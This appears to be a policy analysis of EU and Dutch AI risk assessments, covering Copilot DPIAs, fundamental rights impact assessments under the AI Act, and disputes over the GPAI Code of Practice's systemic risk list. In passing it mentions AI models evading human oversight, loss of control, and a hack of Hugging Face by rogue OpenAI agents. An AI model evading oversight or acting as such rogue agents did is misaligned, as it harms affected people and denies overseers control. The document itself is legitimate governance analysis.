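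Informatiebeveiligingsdienst also shows how much a named use can change the conclusion. For all four high risks, the central assessment recommended not using Copilot until Microsoft acted. The municipal service limited each of these recommendations to the processing of personal data, because some uses, such as writing a short text about an event for residents, carry little or no risk. It also told municipalities never to use Copilot with medical or criminal records. The software and its defects are the same in both cases, which supports the view that the size of a risk depends on the use.

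Organisations have used the central DPIA in different ways. At one public body, compliance officers judged which of its risks applied to their own experiment, according to an entry in the Algoritmeregister, the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. The Amsterdam-Amstelland safety region, VrAA, included the central findings in its risk assessment and disabled some of Copilot's integrations. The city of Amsterdam dropped a planned pilot. Writing a DPIA from scratch is much more work. In Denmark, Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a government agency's own DPIA of Copilot, runs to 245 pages.

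Local assessors also have to notice when the product changes. Privacy Company had already met this problem with Google Workspace, Google's set of office programs. In *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise*, Nas and Terra (2024) describe checking whether Google had dealt with nine high risks identified in 2021. It had, but they came across five new ways in which Google was processing data. One was Smart Compose, which uses machine learning to suggest text as people type. Gmail offered it to users even if administrators had not enabled it. The researchers withdrew their concern after Google clarified that its existing data protection terms covered the feature.

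Copilot has changed in a similar way. On 7 January 2026, less than four months after SURF's update, Microsoft began enabling the AI company Anthropic as a subprocessor for some commercial customers, according to Topedia's *Reminder* (2026). A subprocessor is another company that handles customers' data on the supplier's behalf. A customer that traced where its data went in 2025 might need to do so again.

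### EduGenAI and an unfinished rights assessment

SURF has commissioned a similar DPIA for its own assistant, EduGenAI, which gives students and staff access to many language models, some run on SURF's computers and others by commercial companies. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) describes an assessment made while developers were still building the service, so the assessors could influence its design. With Copilot, by contrast, the buyers had to negotiate for months over documentation and retention. The plans for EduGenAI include removing identifying metadata from each request, masking personal data before a request goes to an outside model, and storing chat histories on the user's device.

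The drawback is that much of the assessment concerns SURF's intentions. Privacy Company rated all 12 risks as low, provided that SURF meets a long list of development goals and then tests the results. The firm mapped the data flows in detail but could not yet test how accurate the models' answers were or how they affected human rights. Users of EduGenAI can also switch models mid-conversation, so a later accuracy test would have to cover each model.

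Alongside the Copilot DPIA, SLM Rijk began a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a Dutch method that covers rights other than privacy. The EU AI Act did not require one for Copilot, but SLM Rijk wanted experience with the method. It stopped before finishing because it found the method poorly suited to a general-purpose system. It said it would look for additional methods and for guidance from the European Commission and the Dutch regulator.

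The same office finished one kind of assessment of Copilot but had to suspend another. SLM Rijk attributed this to the nature and complexity of general-purpose AI. A more specific explanation is that an assessor can trace personal data through a system, but can't trace equal treatment or a fair hearing that way. Whether Copilot endangers these rights depends on what an official uses it for, such as drafting a parking notice or summarising an asylum file.

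In the meantime, SLM Rijk allowed existing pilots to continue if organisations kept them manageable, for example by supervising them properly and excluding both high-risk uses and uses aimed at processing personal data. It advised organisations to start thinking about what they might use Copilot for.

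## The EU AI Act: one assessment of the use and another of the model

SLM Rijk was looking for guidance from the European Commission, which oversees the EU AI Act. The Act requires companies that develop the most capable models to assess those models, and certain organisations that use high-risk systems to assess their own use of them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide current to October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by what they can do.

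### From the model to the employment office

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model, and a software company builds a chatbot for office work on top of it. A public employment office buys the chatbot and uses it to rank its 40,000 registered jobseekers for 2,000 training course places a year.

The developer's duties depend on how much computation it used to train the model. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below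 the threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would put it just above, although the two versions would probably behave much alike. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

A model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk quite narrowly. The risk must be specific to those capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model.

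Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. It must protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a list of systemic risks.

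The developer can do all of this before the model has a customer. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. It writes up its risk assessment for the AI Office, while the software company gets a much less detailed description of what the model can and cannot do.

The software company then has to decide whether its chatbot is a high-risk system. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. An AI agent has to go through the same classification, since the Commission regards agents as AI systems in most cases.

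Classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. If that use is high-risk, the company must assess the risks before it sells the chatbot. The assessment must cover both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The company tells customers about the relevant risks in the instructions for use and keeps the file for the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale.

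Finally, the employment office must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before it first uses the chatbot this way, because it is a public body and its use is high-risk. The FRIA must cover the six items listed in Article 27(1).

| Item | What the deployer must set out | What the employment office might write |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | Caseworkers choose 2,000 people a year for courses, starting from the chatbot's ranking |
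| (b) | For how long and how often it will use it | Once a month for three years |
| (c) | The kinds of people the use is likely to affect in that context | 40,000 jobseekers, in particular older people, carers returning to work and people writing in a second language |
| (d) | The specific harms those people risk, given what the provider has disclosed | The chatbot ranks people lower for gaps in their CVs or for clumsy sentences |
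| (e) | Human oversight, following the instructions for use | A caseworker reads every file near the cut-off |
| (f) | What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Repeat the selection; a named manager is responsible; jobseekers can appeal within 30 days |

The office can fill in every row because it has named a use. If it had bought the chatbot so that staff could "work faster", it would struggle to fill in rows (c) and (d), as the invented employer did with its general assistant.

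The office sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority and, as a public authority, enters a summary of the findings in an EU database. *Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the office to reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case or one made by the provider. The office may also refer to its DPIA instead of repeating it, under wording that appears to come from the 2026 amendment. It must update the form when it "considers" that something has changed, which is a weak requirement if the software company switches to a new model without telling anyone.

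Article 27 covers fewer organisations than its title suggests. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not apply to systems for critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, even when a public body runs them.

### The two assessments side by side

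| | Deployer's assessment under Article 27 | Developer's assessment under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One high-risk system in one organisation's work | The model, in whatever products it ends up |
| Unit of harm | Harm to identified groups of people | A significant effect on the EU market or society that can spread through many products |
| Timing | Before first use, then when the deployer thinks something has changed | From before release, for as long as the model is on the market |
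| Evidence | The deployer's knowledge of its own work, and the provider's instructions | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and incident reports |
| Reader | The national market surveillance authority | The AI Office |

Neither assessment can replace the other because they consider different units of harm. If the chatbot causes 150 jobseekers to unfairly lose a place on a course, the harm is serious for them but far too small to count as a systemic risk. If the underlying model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the developer should find out, but the employment office's assessment does not cover that risk.

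The two assessments also require very different evidence. The developer has to test its model, but Article 27 does not require the office to test anything. The office could complete the form without running a single old case through the chatbot. This seems a missed opportunity, since the office could use last year's files to check whether the chatbot marks down carers, while the developer does not even know about the training courses.

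Both regulators depend heavily on what the assessors tell them. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify details such as computing use and test results for itself.

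The AI Office can at least question developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk also relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents. No deployer has yet faced comparable questions about a FRIA, because the duty to write one has not begun.

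### What falls between them

Many risky uses are covered by neither assessment. The invented employer's ranking tool is on the high-risk list, so its vendor must assess it. But the employer is a private company that provides no public service, so it doesn't have to write a FRIA. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to check in advance how the tool treats that employer's own applicants, the kind of check that revealed the 180 lost interviews. Data protection law may still require a DPIA.

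Uses that are not on the list get even less scrutiny. If a letting agent asks a chatbot which of thirty applicants would make the quietest tenant, the agent does not have to write a FRIA, because choosing tenants for a private landlord is not a listed use. The model's developer is not considering tenant selection either. Chatting with teenagers, as Snap's My AI does, is also not on the list. The Act bans AI that harmfully exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the ban only helps once someone has recognised the harm.

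Under Article 6(3), even a listed use is not high-risk if the system does not materially influence the decision. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, gives the Commission's examples, which include sorting documents and reorganising information without judging the case. The exemption does not cover profiling (evaluating people from their personal data). The boundary will be hard to draw for a chatbot. Shortening a jobseeker's twelve-page file to half a page for a caseworker looks like reorganising information, but if the summary leaves out a disability, the caseworker may well decide differently.

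Small harms from an ordinary model are the hardest to assign to either assessment. In the earlier example, a fault in a popular model led ten thousand employers to each turn down six good applicants a year. If the developer trained the model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, the Act does not presume systemic risk. Even above the threshold, the fault may fall outside the definition of systemic risk, because turning down good applicants is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities.

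The Commission can designate such a model if its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The model in the example could meet that threshold, though perhaps not if the employers are customers of the toolmakers and have never registered with the model's developer. Someone would also have to notice the fault. If all ten thousand employers were public bodies, the authorities would hold ten thousand completed forms, but Article 27 doesn't require deployers to include numbers in them, so the authorities might have no figures to add up.

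### A purpose for a model that has none

The legal scholar Claire Boine and the computer scientist David Rolnick identified the difficulty with "intended purpose" before the Act was final. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023), they trace the idea to product safety law and argue that the Commission adopted it because it thought of AI as statistical software. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American probation officers used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. An officer entered a few facts, such as age and number of previous arrests, and received a score. An assessor of COMPAS would have known its purpose, its setting and the people it affected before starting the assessment.

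The Commission set out its approach in a white paper in February 2020. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-3, then one of the best language models, which Boine and Rolnick say had no intended purpose. The Commission still kept its approach when it proposed the Act in April 2021. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices shaped a decision after the reasons for them had weakened. When ChatGPT became popular, legislators added provisions on general-purpose AI to a text "entirely built around end uses and intended purposes", which Boine and Rolnick consider a poor fit.

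They were writing about Parliament's draft of June 2023, and the final Act addresses part of their criticism. Under Articles 51 and 55, a developer must look for systemic risks because of what its model can do, regardless of the model's intended purpose.

But the criticism still applies to systems such as ChatGPT and Copilot, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. A provider that describes its chatbot as a helpful assistant for everything has named no high-risk use, even though people can use the chatbot for one, such as ranking job applicants. On a literal reading of the Act, a provider has fewer duties the more vaguely it describes its system.

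### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission tries to remove that advantage in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Under paragraph 12, a regulator would look at everything the provider has written about the system, from the contract and usage policy to the advertising. If these materials present the system as useful across contexts, and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the regulator would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, which would make the system high-risk. This applies especially to high-risk uses that the system could perform and that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

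The European Commission wants any limits on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials, so a disclaimer alone is not enough. Suppose the software company sells its chatbot as "one assistant for every desk", shows it picking the best of five job applicants in a promotional video, and forbids its use in recruitment in clause 14 of its terms. The clause would not rule out recruitment, because the video advertises that use.

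A provider can accept that its system is high-risk. It must then assess uses in areas including hiring, education, benefits, policing, asylum and the courts, and meet the Act's requirements for all of them. This is a lot of work, but the list of uses is finite, whereas a purpose such as "help staff with their work" leaves the range of uses open. A provider can instead exclude the high-risk uses everywhere, provided it does so in good faith. Most sellers of general chatbots will probably prefer this because it costs much less.

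When a provider excludes high-risk uses, the duty to assess them can shift to the deployer. The European Commission notes that a deployer can take on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the employment office ranks jobseekers with a chatbot whose maker has consistently ruled out this use, the office may have to do the provider's risk assessment as well as its own, without access to the model and probably without any staff who have ever tested one. That might persuade the office to buy a tool designed for ranking jobseekers, which could be a good result.

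If a manager pastes forty CVs into the assistant one afternoon, that is a high-risk use, but it is less clear whether the organisation has changed the assistant's purpose. In most organisations, nobody else would know it had happened. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the AI value chain.

Paragraph 12 also blurs the distinction between intended purpose and misuse that the Commission draws two paragraphs earlier. Misuse is by definition use outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 treats a foreseeable use as part of the intended purpose if the provider has failed to exclude it. Using the chatbot on the same forty CVs could therefore fall under either category depending on how the provider advertises it, even though the chatbot and the applicants are the same. This is a reasonable way to allocate responsibility, because a company that profits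 from selling a product for every use should be responsible for every use. It is a weaker way to find risks, because a provider can reduce the scope of its assessment by changing its advertising.

SLM Rijk began assessing Copilot voluntarily. Once the rules start, a similar office might have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the draft guidelines, that would depend partly on whether Microsoft's manuals, contracts and advertising all consistently exclude the high-risk uses.

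The guidelines will still influence enforcement, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, predicts that authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need a record of its reasons. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December.

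### The draft form and the delay

Deployers will have to write their FRIAs on a standard form. The European Commission announced a draft template on 16 November 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office wrote the template with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template's questions follow the six items of Article 27(1), and a draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must do an assessment, when they must do it and how it relates to the provider's duties.

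None of the six items in Article 27(1) concerns general-purpose systems, and the Commission's description of the form mentions no question about them. A deployer of a general chatbot would therefore describe its process, the affected groups and the specific risks under the same headings as a deployer of a credit-scoring tool. The six items would not prompt the chatbot's deployer to say what else its staff could do with the chatbot, or how it would detect those other uses.

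The Commission also asked for volunteers to try the form on one of their own systems, with a deadline of 4 December. If too many applied, it planned to choose volunteers balanced across areas of use, kinds and sizes of deployer, and member states. The criteria did not include a balance between narrow and general-purpose systems, so the trial may not show how well the form works for a chatbot.

Researchers have also developed their own assessment forms. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025) combine a questionnaire with a matrix. They discuss generative AI but test their method on a single use case, LoanLens.

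Deployers may need the help. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many people working with high-risk systems did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to a summary by the EU's asylum agency, *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (EUAA, 2025).

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027, which is also when the FRIA duty starts. The rules for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to European Parliament Research, one reason for the delays was that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. They published one, on quality management,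 in October 2026, and are still working on the rest.

Because of the delay, there will be sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, when the AI Office can enforce a developer's duty to assess its model but no deployer has a duty to write a FRIA. The employment office might have even longer. According to the European Commission, the high-risk rules apply to systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The date that applies could depend on whether a newer model inside the same chatbot counts as a significant design change, which the draft's paragraph on the subject does not settle.

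## The EU Code of Practice: the dispute over which risks to look for in a model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to look for systemic risks, but it doesn't list any. A developer still has to decide whether to test its model for help with nerve agents, prejudice against job applicants, or something else. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice that would settle the question. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025) gave developers a procedure for finding risks, plus four risks that they must always assess. Much of the argument over the drafts was about whether developers should also have to assess discrimination, invasions of privacy and sexual abuse images.

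Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Other developers must show compliance another way. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code and that Meta had refused to sign it.

### How a developer draws up its list

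Under Measure 2.1, the developer compiles a list of risks that its model could pose. It starts from five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1, worded almost directly from the Act's definition of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on the appendix's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to mental health, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It has to take account of research, past incidents, experience with similar models and anything relevant that the AI Office has published or passed on.

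The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Appendix 1.2 lists the definition's three conditions (specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact and spread at scale) as "essential" characteristics, and six others as contributing characteristics, such as speed, irreversibility and growth with the number of users. The possible sources in Appendix 1.3 include 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of the model's configuration and surroundings. Among them are the ability to evade human oversight, discriminatory bias and the number of business users. After this analysis, the developer decides which of the risks are systemic.

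Four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4 go on the list whatever the developer decides:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
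- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Measure 2.2 requires the developer to write scenarios in which each risk on the list comes about. These scenarios supply, in invented form, some of the detail about users, purposes and settings that a general-purpose model lacks. For example, a developer might imagine a chemistry graduate with a rented workshop and six months to spare, and then assess the risk much as an ordinary impact assessor would for a real user.

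The developer must then test the model, and Measure 3.2 requires the tests to include open-ended exploration "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is the Code's main provision for emergent hazards, but it is part of the analysis of risks already on the list. Testers probing a model's hacking skills may happen to find something unrelated, and the developer should then take that into account when it next compiles a list. But the Code doesn't clearly require anyone to explore a model without a particular risk in mind.

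Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines measurable tiers for each risk, based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For biological risk, a developer might set one tier at answering textbook questions about pathogens and a higher one at guiding a novice through laboratory work. The developer may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case the model can do more than the tests showed. CSET sees value in fixing the tiers early, because a company can't then quietly relax its standard just before a launch, but the company still sets that standard itself.

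### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The experts' first draft, from November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automation of AI research using models; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The chairs of the drafting groups left open how to treat AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images, and asked for suggestions.

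The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 split the risks into two tiers. The upper tier had five "selected" risks, since automated research had become part of a risk called loss of human oversight. It still included large-scale illegal discrimination, and one example was models that transfer discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems. The lower tier, which developers promised only to consider, included privacy, child abuse material and intimate images.

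The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, moved discrimination from the upper tier to an appendix headed "other types of risks for potential consideration", where it joined privacy and the two kinds of images. The draft also changed the developers' task, so that they would now commit to "selecting" the risks significant enough to deserve further assessment.

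| Draft | Always assessed | Discrimination | Child abuse material and intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Six risks | Compulsory | Open question |
| Second, December 2024 | Five risks | Compulsory | Lower tier, to be considered |
| Third, March 2025 | Four risks | Optional appendix | Optional appendix |
| Final, July 2025 | Four risks | Must be considered when compiling the list | Must be considered when compiling the list |

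In the final text, the chairs dropped the optional appendix and replaced "selecting" with "identifying". Developers now have to draw on discrimination, privacy and abuse images when they compile their lists of risks. The chairs also added the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk. The specified risks are still the same four as in March. A developer has to assess these four in every case, but assesses discrimination in depth only if it first concludes that the risk is systemic. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief from the European Policy Centre, are therefore too generous when they welcome the final version for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. They still want discrimination added to the specified risks at the next review, due by 2027.

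### The chairs' case and the replies to it

The chairs defended the third draft by describing the optional risks as serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". According to the groups that wrote to the Commission in protest, the chairs argued that harms to fundamental rights and children's rights arise more clearly in finished systems, so the companies that build those systems should deal with them. The chairs also wanted to keep compliance easy by staying close to safety frameworks many companies already had.

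There are good reasons to assess discrimination downstream. The hypothetical employer could find that its ranking tool is biased against women by testing the tool on last year's applications. It would have learned much less from a score on a general test of bias. The developer of the underlying model has never seen those applications, doesn't know what the job requires, and may not know that anyone is using the model to rank applicants.

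In *Civil society’s urgent warning*, the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and more than a dozen other signatories told Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen that these risks also depend on how developers train and fine-tune a model. They argued that the Act requires developers to assess every systemic risk, even when someone else must assess it too. They also warned that, under the third draft, outside evaluators would examine only the risks the developer had identified, so if a developer left out discrimination, the evaluators would not examine it either.

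Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act had already objected in a letter published on 25 March 2025. They included representatives of the Spanish presidency of the Council and members of Parliament who had led the work on the law. As the civil society groups quote the letter, the legislators considered systemic risks significant because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects, and saw no need to narrow them further by severity.

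The most detailed reply, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the digital rights organisation CDT Europe, examines each of the "other laws". The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply to many products built on a frontier model, and few private deployers have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. Even the maker of a high-risk ranking tool has to manage only the risks it can reduce through its own design or instructions, and it can do little about prejudice already in the model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights.

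CDT's survey largely answers the legal half of the chairs' argument. Discrimination may well be easier to measure downstream, but that doesn't help if the people downstream have no duty to measure it. The chairs had also taken a different view three months earlier, when they put discrimination in the second draft's upper tier. One consideration in choosing risks for that tier was whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess them.

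Others thought that the compulsory list was already too long. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure. It said that developers had no scientific consensus to follow on the other three risks, and proposed moving them to the optional list for the time being. It argued that large companies could always produce some vaguely related test results, while small ones that relied on shared, published methods could not. Hugging Face also called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. That judgement now looks weaker, as Uuk reports that Virkkunen now cites a hack of Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents as the sort of incident that is likely to recur.

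### What the definition allows

The chairs argue that the legal definition of systemic risk covers only risks that result from what the most advanced models can do. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call this the "core component" of the definition. They drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also asked the Commission to clarify that it would enforce the chapter's duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

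Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and adds conditions about impact and spread. CDT complains that this creates two hurdles, since a model must count as highly capable and the risk must be connected to those capabilities. But the chairs took the second hurdle from the Act. The legislators' point about reach doesn't remove it, because reach is one way to meet the condition on impact and has no bearing on whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

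The same article also lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage, so the chairs could not exclude discrimination as a category. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified, alongside harm to privacy, weapons, hacking and problems of control. A recital can't override an article, but it can guide its interpretation, and it would be odd to read the definition so narrowly that it could never cover a risk the preamble gives as an example.

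The dispute then depends on how the word "specific" is read. On a strict reading, a risk qualifies only if less advanced models don't pose it. Few risks would clearly meet that test. Hugging Face saw no convincing evidence that state-of-the-art performance plays a major role in online misinformation, so a strict reader might have to remove manipulation from the compulsory list. On a looser reading, a risk qualifies if it grows substantially with capability. The recital supports this reading by describing systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach.

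Discrimination might pass the looser test. CDT cites research in which larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. If that pattern holds more widely, some kinds of discrimination get worse as models improve. One line of research on one dialect doesn't establish this for hiring in Europe, but it shows that a developer can't dismiss the possibility without testing.

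The argument for leaving risks to downstream assessors is weakest for sexual images. Even Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children. But image generators well behind the frontier can produce such images, so the argument that the risk is specific to advanced models is also weak. The definition could therefore let a developer set aside one of the few harms that nearly everyone agrees a model should never produce. Within six months of the Code's publication, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were making sexualised images of real people without their consent.

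### Sixty thousand interviews

The invented employers show how the final procedure would work for discrimination. Ten thousand of them each receive 6,000 applications a year, and all use ranking tools built on the same frontier model. Suppose that 5% of applicants, or 300 at each employer, belong to an ethnic minority whose members tend to phrase things slightly differently, and that the model ranks them a little lower because of this. They are as well qualified as everyone else, so 20% of them (60 at each employer) should get interviews, but only 18% (54) do. Across all the employers, the minority loses 60,000 interviews a year.

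No single employer is likely to find this in its own results. Even with a fair tool, the number of interviews would vary by about seven from year to year by chance (the standard deviation is the square root of 300 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 6.9), so a shortfall of six would not stand out. Someone who pooled the results of a hundred employers would expect 6,000 interviews and count 5,400, while chance would account for a difference of only about 70. The developer could test for the problem without the employers' data. It could take 10,000 CVs, rewrite each one in the minority's phrasing without changing the qualifications, and check whether the model recommends about 200 fewer for interview.

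Downstream assessment, which the chairs prefer, therefore works much better for large faults in a single tool than for small faults that thousands of tools share. The employer whose tool picked far too few women could see the problem because 180 of an expected 600 interviews a year were missing.

Under the final Code, the developer must start by considering this risk, since non-discrimination is one of the examples under fundamental rights. The Code also lists bias among the model tendencies and the number of business users among the other sources of risk. The fault clearly spreads through the products built on the model, and 60,000 lost interviews a year is arguably a significant impact. It is less clear whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer could argue that it is, because only a very capable model can detect such faint differences in phrasing once the names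 are gone, or that it isn't, because crude keyword filters have been rejecting good applicants for years. Both answers are defensible, but the second would cost the developer much less.

If the developer answers yes, it writes a scenario, runs tests such as the one with the rewritten CVs, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Capability tiers suit this kind of risk poorly, because people don't generally think of prejudice as a skill that a model acquires by degrees. The Code allows other criteria for risks outside the specified four, so the developer might decide, for example, that interview rates for equally qualified groups may differ by no more than half a percentage point. If the gap were two points, it would have to correct the model before releasing it.

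If the developer answers no, the assessment of discrimination ends. The developer's report to the AI Office must still describe how it identified risks, but Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require a reason for each risk it rejected. The employers and the makers of their tools don't receive that report and wouldn't learn anything from their own figures. Applicants could therefore lose the 60,000 interviews every year even if everyone followed the rules.

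### What developers and the AI Office have done since

Developers' practices before the Code give some idea of which risks they look for when they can choose. The chairs had pointed to nine companies' existing safety frameworks as a model, but the civil society groups found that only one made a serious attempt to address human rights and child abuse content. Meta's and Google's frameworks didn't mention bias or discrimination. Testing for more dramatic risks was also patchy. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism or cyberterrorism.

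Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers now identify more risks than the specified four. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET regards this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. Some companies have described their approach voluntarily. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. But outsiders would learn much more from a list of the risks a company considered and rejected than from its own account of its compliance.

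The AI Office can't easily compare developers' results even for biological risk, which all of them must assess. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. They have also concentrated on models in ordinary public release and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users a model on special terms and can change the risk considerably. The context of use therefore matters even for a hazard that people look for in the model itself.

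In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) complains more broadly that developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For the invented hiring model, this classification could reveal that a developer had read "specific" strictly, which at present might appear only as a missing entry in a confidential report.

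The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections. Its first information requests, in August 2026, included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The channel for downstream companies could be important for detecting discrimination. A firm that supplies ranking tools to hundreds of employers could pool their results, notice the shortfall and report it, which would give the model's developer evidence to consider in its next assessment.

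The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and where these affected the EU, according to a report relayed by Uuk. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The questions that have become public relate mostly to cyber offence and loss of control, which developers had to assess under every draft of the Code. Starting with these risks is reasonable after a year of serious incidents, but it gives developers little reason to spend more time on discrimination.

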